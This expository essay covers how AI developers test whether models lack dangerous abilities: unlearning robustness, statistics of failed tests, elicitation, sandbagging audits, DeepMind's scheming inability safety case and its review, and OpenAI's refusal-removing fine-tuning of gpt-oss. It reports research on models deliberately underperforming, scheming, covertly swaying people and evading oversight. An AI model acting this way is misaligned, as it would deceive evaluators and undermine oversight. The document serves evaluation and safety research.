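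A variant of DETER shows that a model's initial lack of knowledge can be a misleading measure of protection. Training software keeps a running record of recent changes to the weights, and DETER keeps separate records for ordinary steps and suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used one record for both, the finished model was far worse at medicine, which looked like stronger protection, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model was also much worse at biology.

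The evidence for an advantage over token filtering is weaker. When tested on medical questions rather than the text of papers, the two methods performed equally by the end of the attack at the two largest model sizes. The researchers also pretrained only one model for each setting and tested a limited range of attacks.

The absolute cost is still tiny. Two million tokens is probably no more than a few hundred research papers. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, processing them would take less than a minute on the chip that Maiwald and colleagues priced at $4 an hour. A twentyfold increase would matter more where recovery is already expensive. It would raise the cost for the largest protein model, for example, from at most $79 to at most about $1,600, but nobody has tested whether suppression works as well on that model.

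## Showing that a model cannot do something

A single working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a model that has failed a hundred times might still succeed on the next attempt with a better prompt or another tool. This makes it hard for developers to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it couldn't do serious damage.

If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the rate could still be almost 3%, which would give an attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success in another 100 tries. The bound also covers only the kind of attempt the tester made, so repeated failures with a bad prompt are no evidence about whether a better prompt would work.

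How much a failed test is worth depends on how often a model that has the ability would fail it anyway. Call this chance q, and let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. If a model without the ability always fails, Bayes' rule gives

P(unable | failed) = (1 − π) / (1 − π + πq).

The table shows the probability that a model is unable after it has failed.

| Chance that an able model fails (q) | Ability 50% likely beforehand | Ability 90% likely beforehand |
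|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% |

The right-hand column is closer to the situation of a developer whose newest model is good at most things. For this developer, the odds are roughly even that the model has an ability the test didn't find, even if the test detects that ability in nine out of ten models that have it.

### Why tests miss abilities

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Testers who do it badly underestimate the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Refusals can hide even more of a model's ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025)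 reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of free-text questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra practice in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

The opposite mistake is to supply the ability in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of including a French dictionary when testing whether a model can translate French words.

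A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, distinguish sandbagging that a developer builds in from sandbagging that a model starts on its own, and cite experiments in which models underperformed without being explicitly told to. A developer could use sandbagging to deceive auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Sandbagging could also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, suggest that training a model not to refuse openly might lead it to give deliberately poor answers instead.

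Under-elicitation and sandbagging both raise q, but more testing effort is a better remedy for under-elicitation, because a sandbagging model might recognize the new test too.

Clinicians can use a multiple-choice test to check whether a patient is faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing scores at chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to language models, but finds that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second of four options scores about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing.

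### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes three arguments a safety case can rest on. The inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. The control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and the trustworthiness argument is that it would not try. Developers can support an inability argument by showing that the model fails tests of the harmful act even after serious efforts to draw out the ability, or that it lacks some other ability the act requires.

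In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for missing prerequisites of this sort. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument, which comes down to two premises:

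severe harm by scheming → stealth ∧ awareness
¬stealth ∨ ¬awareness

"Stealth" means the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can. "Awareness" means a basic understanding of the model's own situation, including the ability to use that knowledge. If scheming requires both abilities and Gemini lacks at least one, it can't cause severe harm by scheming. This argument is convenient because DeepMind has to show only one gap and doesn't have to prove anything about Gemini's goals.

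For the first premise, the researchers cited earlier work on why a scheming AI would need to understand its situation. To support the requirement for stealth, they compared AIs with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be about as skilled as those people to succeed.

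The researchers ran five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness for the second premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests that most directly measured covert action and didn't reliably pass the awareness tests. The researchers acknowledged that they compared the model with only a few people, that sandbagging could have lowered its scores, and that companies might supervise AI less closely than they supervise staff. They expected the argument to hold for immediate successors released within four months.

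### What the reviewers accepted and what they didn't

Barrett and colleagues, a team of six with little access to DeepMind, spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the argument. They praised its clarity, the thought behind the tests, and DeepMind's decision to publish both. They also asked, for each claim, whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They found the same levels of support for the two corresponding claims about awareness.

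One reason is that many of the tests added little evidence. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were essentially the same test of whether the model would notice and remove a restriction that kept it from finishing a task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which if anything counts against the claim.

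DeepMind also mostly tested the model by itself. A company that deploys such a model gives it instructions, tools, and perhaps a memory of earlier sessions. These can supply knowledge the model would otherwise have to work out, or let it combine many innocent-looking steps into a harmful one. This objection seems to me the hardest to answer with more tests of the same kind.

Barrett and colleagues dispute the first premise by citing two disasters. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software change sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

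These examples show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, although Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. They are weaker evidence about scheming, since both were accidents. But a scheming AI could cause such an outage deliberately, and getting one bad change past a tired reviewer takes much less skill than a long campaign of deception.

The reviewers also want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities instead of just one. They argue that a stealthy model without awareness could find what it needs to know in its prompt, and that an aware model without stealth could act openly if employees took its side. Both examples amount to further objections to the first premise, because one missing ability would be enough if that premise were true.

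Sandbagging makes the second premise circular. A model needs some awareness of its situation to fail a test strategically, and a model with that awareness could deliberately fail the tests meant to detect it. Scores alone can't distinguish such a model from one that lacks the awareness. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but took no measures against it.

They recommend that developers define the harm, the system and the setting that a safety case covers. In DeepMind's case, "internal deployment" could have meant one laboratory or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. Developers should also publish how they elicited the model's abilities and which changes would make the argument invalid. This last point matters because companies are working hard to improve planning and awareness, which make a model more useful. Reviewers should list the ways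 a system could cause harm before they read the developer's own list.

The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which would take about three billion independent tests to show by the 3/n rule. They conclude that behavioural tests can't provide such assurance without other evidence, for example about how the company manages changes and supervises its systems. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research, and they accept that its gaps are typical of the field. The argument holds up fairly well as research, but it would be too weak as the main reason to give a model access to important systems.

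### Hiding an ability to see who finds it

Testers can estimate q by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether their methods find it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which gave good answers when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. They knew how much ability there was to find because the password still worked.

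On three of four tasks (programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions), training on good demonstrations brought the locked models close to the score they reached with the password. A single demonstration often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. On the fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, training on reference answers left a large gap, which closed when the researchers used demonstrations from the model that the locked one had learned to imitate.

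The demonstrations had to be good. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, supplied them, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real ability. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because there may be nobody who can demonstrate what they can do.

If testers can recognize a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's successes. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating one that rarely solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked into producing random text.

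These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. Small models that learned the lock from the start of training, instead of in later fine-tuning, needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A model that hides an ability for reasons of its own might also follow a more complicated rule than checking for a password.

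### Auditors against sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI, made the task harder by having one team hide abilities from another. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. It also gave some models distracting habits, such as using double negatives, to make models without hidden abilities look suspicious.

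The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

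Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. One correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but training sometimes improved the innocent models too. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to catch a cheating developer. It matters less for an inability argument, which depends on how well the model can do and not on why it did badly before. (As with the retraining test for hidden knowledge, some of the improvement may be new learning.)

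The demonstration worked only if it came from a test on which the model was sandbagging. Training the model not to refuse didn't work. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others, even behind different passwords, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked achieved little. A tester therefore needs at least one good answer to the kind of question on which the model is sandbagging.

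Niyigaba and colleagues try to do without such answers. They recorded the activity of individual attention heads while four models answered questions honestly and while the same models underperformed on instruction. Heads that normally varied together did so less during underperformance. In all 16 combinations of model and method, switching off the heads that had changed most recovered more of the lost performance than switching off randomly chosen heads. Doing so lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. However, the size of the recovery differed between models, and the method requires honest answers for comparison, which someone who doesn't know what makes a model sandbag may not have.

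### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

DeepMind's argument was about a model that stays on the company's computers. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to consider what other people might turn the model into. Wallace and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

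The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on specialist questions and using a web browser for biology, and on 264 capture-the-flag challenges for cybersecurity.

The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, another OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

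OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach this level either.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is much better than counting how often the released model refuses. OpenAI states which changes the attacker may make and roughly how much they can spend, as anyone claiming inability should. But the result is a lower bound on how capable an attacker can make gpt-oss, and it is also an upper bound only if no attacker within that budget does better than OpenAI did.

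Some evidence suggests that OpenAI came close to bringing out gpt-oss's full abilities. It used the same training software as for its own reasoning models, and none of the other methods it tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. One of these was training on successful demonstrations from a precursor of o3. Good demonstrations readily unlock hidden abilities, so their small effect here makes it less likely that gpt-oss had much ability left to uncover.

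Wallace and colleagues list several things that a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training dataset was fairly small, and they gave the model only basic tools. Many of its failures in cybersecurity came from managing time badly or giving up too soon, and better software around the model might fix some of these. They also didn't retrain it on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Doing so might not have helped much, because o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology data, did no better in biology. But that comparison covers only a partial reduction in the data.

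Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if given 367 tries at each. That many tries would probably attract attention on a live network, but not if the attacker were searching public code for flaws on their own computer.

The team also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss before the extra training. The team didn't fine-tune the other models, so comparing them with the fine-tuned gpt-oss probably overstates how much the release added. But the researchers warn that a series of releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. The test also can't cover methods that attackers invent later, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

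### Refusal training as evidence of inability

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers developers a set of reusable arguments. One of them, the "intrinsic argument", is meant to show that a model's internal behaviour limits the risk. The paper's example says that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and adds in the same sentence that safety training makes the system refuse disallowed instructions "across tested scenarios".

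The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the second statement is meant to support the first or is a separate example. The surrounding text suggests it is meant as support. The paper's example of a control argument also uses semicolons, and its statements clearly form one argument. A summary table classifies the intrinsic argument as deductive and describes refusal as a built-in property that inherently prevents unsafe actions. The paper says elsewhere, though, that such arguments need empirical support, including adversarial testing.

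A model's refusals in tests don't show that it is unable to do what it refuses to do. They can't establish what it will do in untested scenarios, let alone after someone has changed its weights. The gpt-oss experiment is a direct counterexample, since a model trained to refuse almost stopped refusing after further training and was still capable. More testing wouldn't solve this problem, because refusals are evidence about a model's behavior, not its abilities.

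The paper's control argument is more careful. It assumes that the system could cause serious harm, and adds the conditions that nobody will modify it to do so or steal its weights. An argument from refusals needs the same conditions. If they hold, a developer could claim that a model kept on the company's computers refuses a certain class of requests at a measured rate under the attacks testers have tried. This would be a trustworthiness argument in Dassanayake and colleagues' terms, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make this claim.
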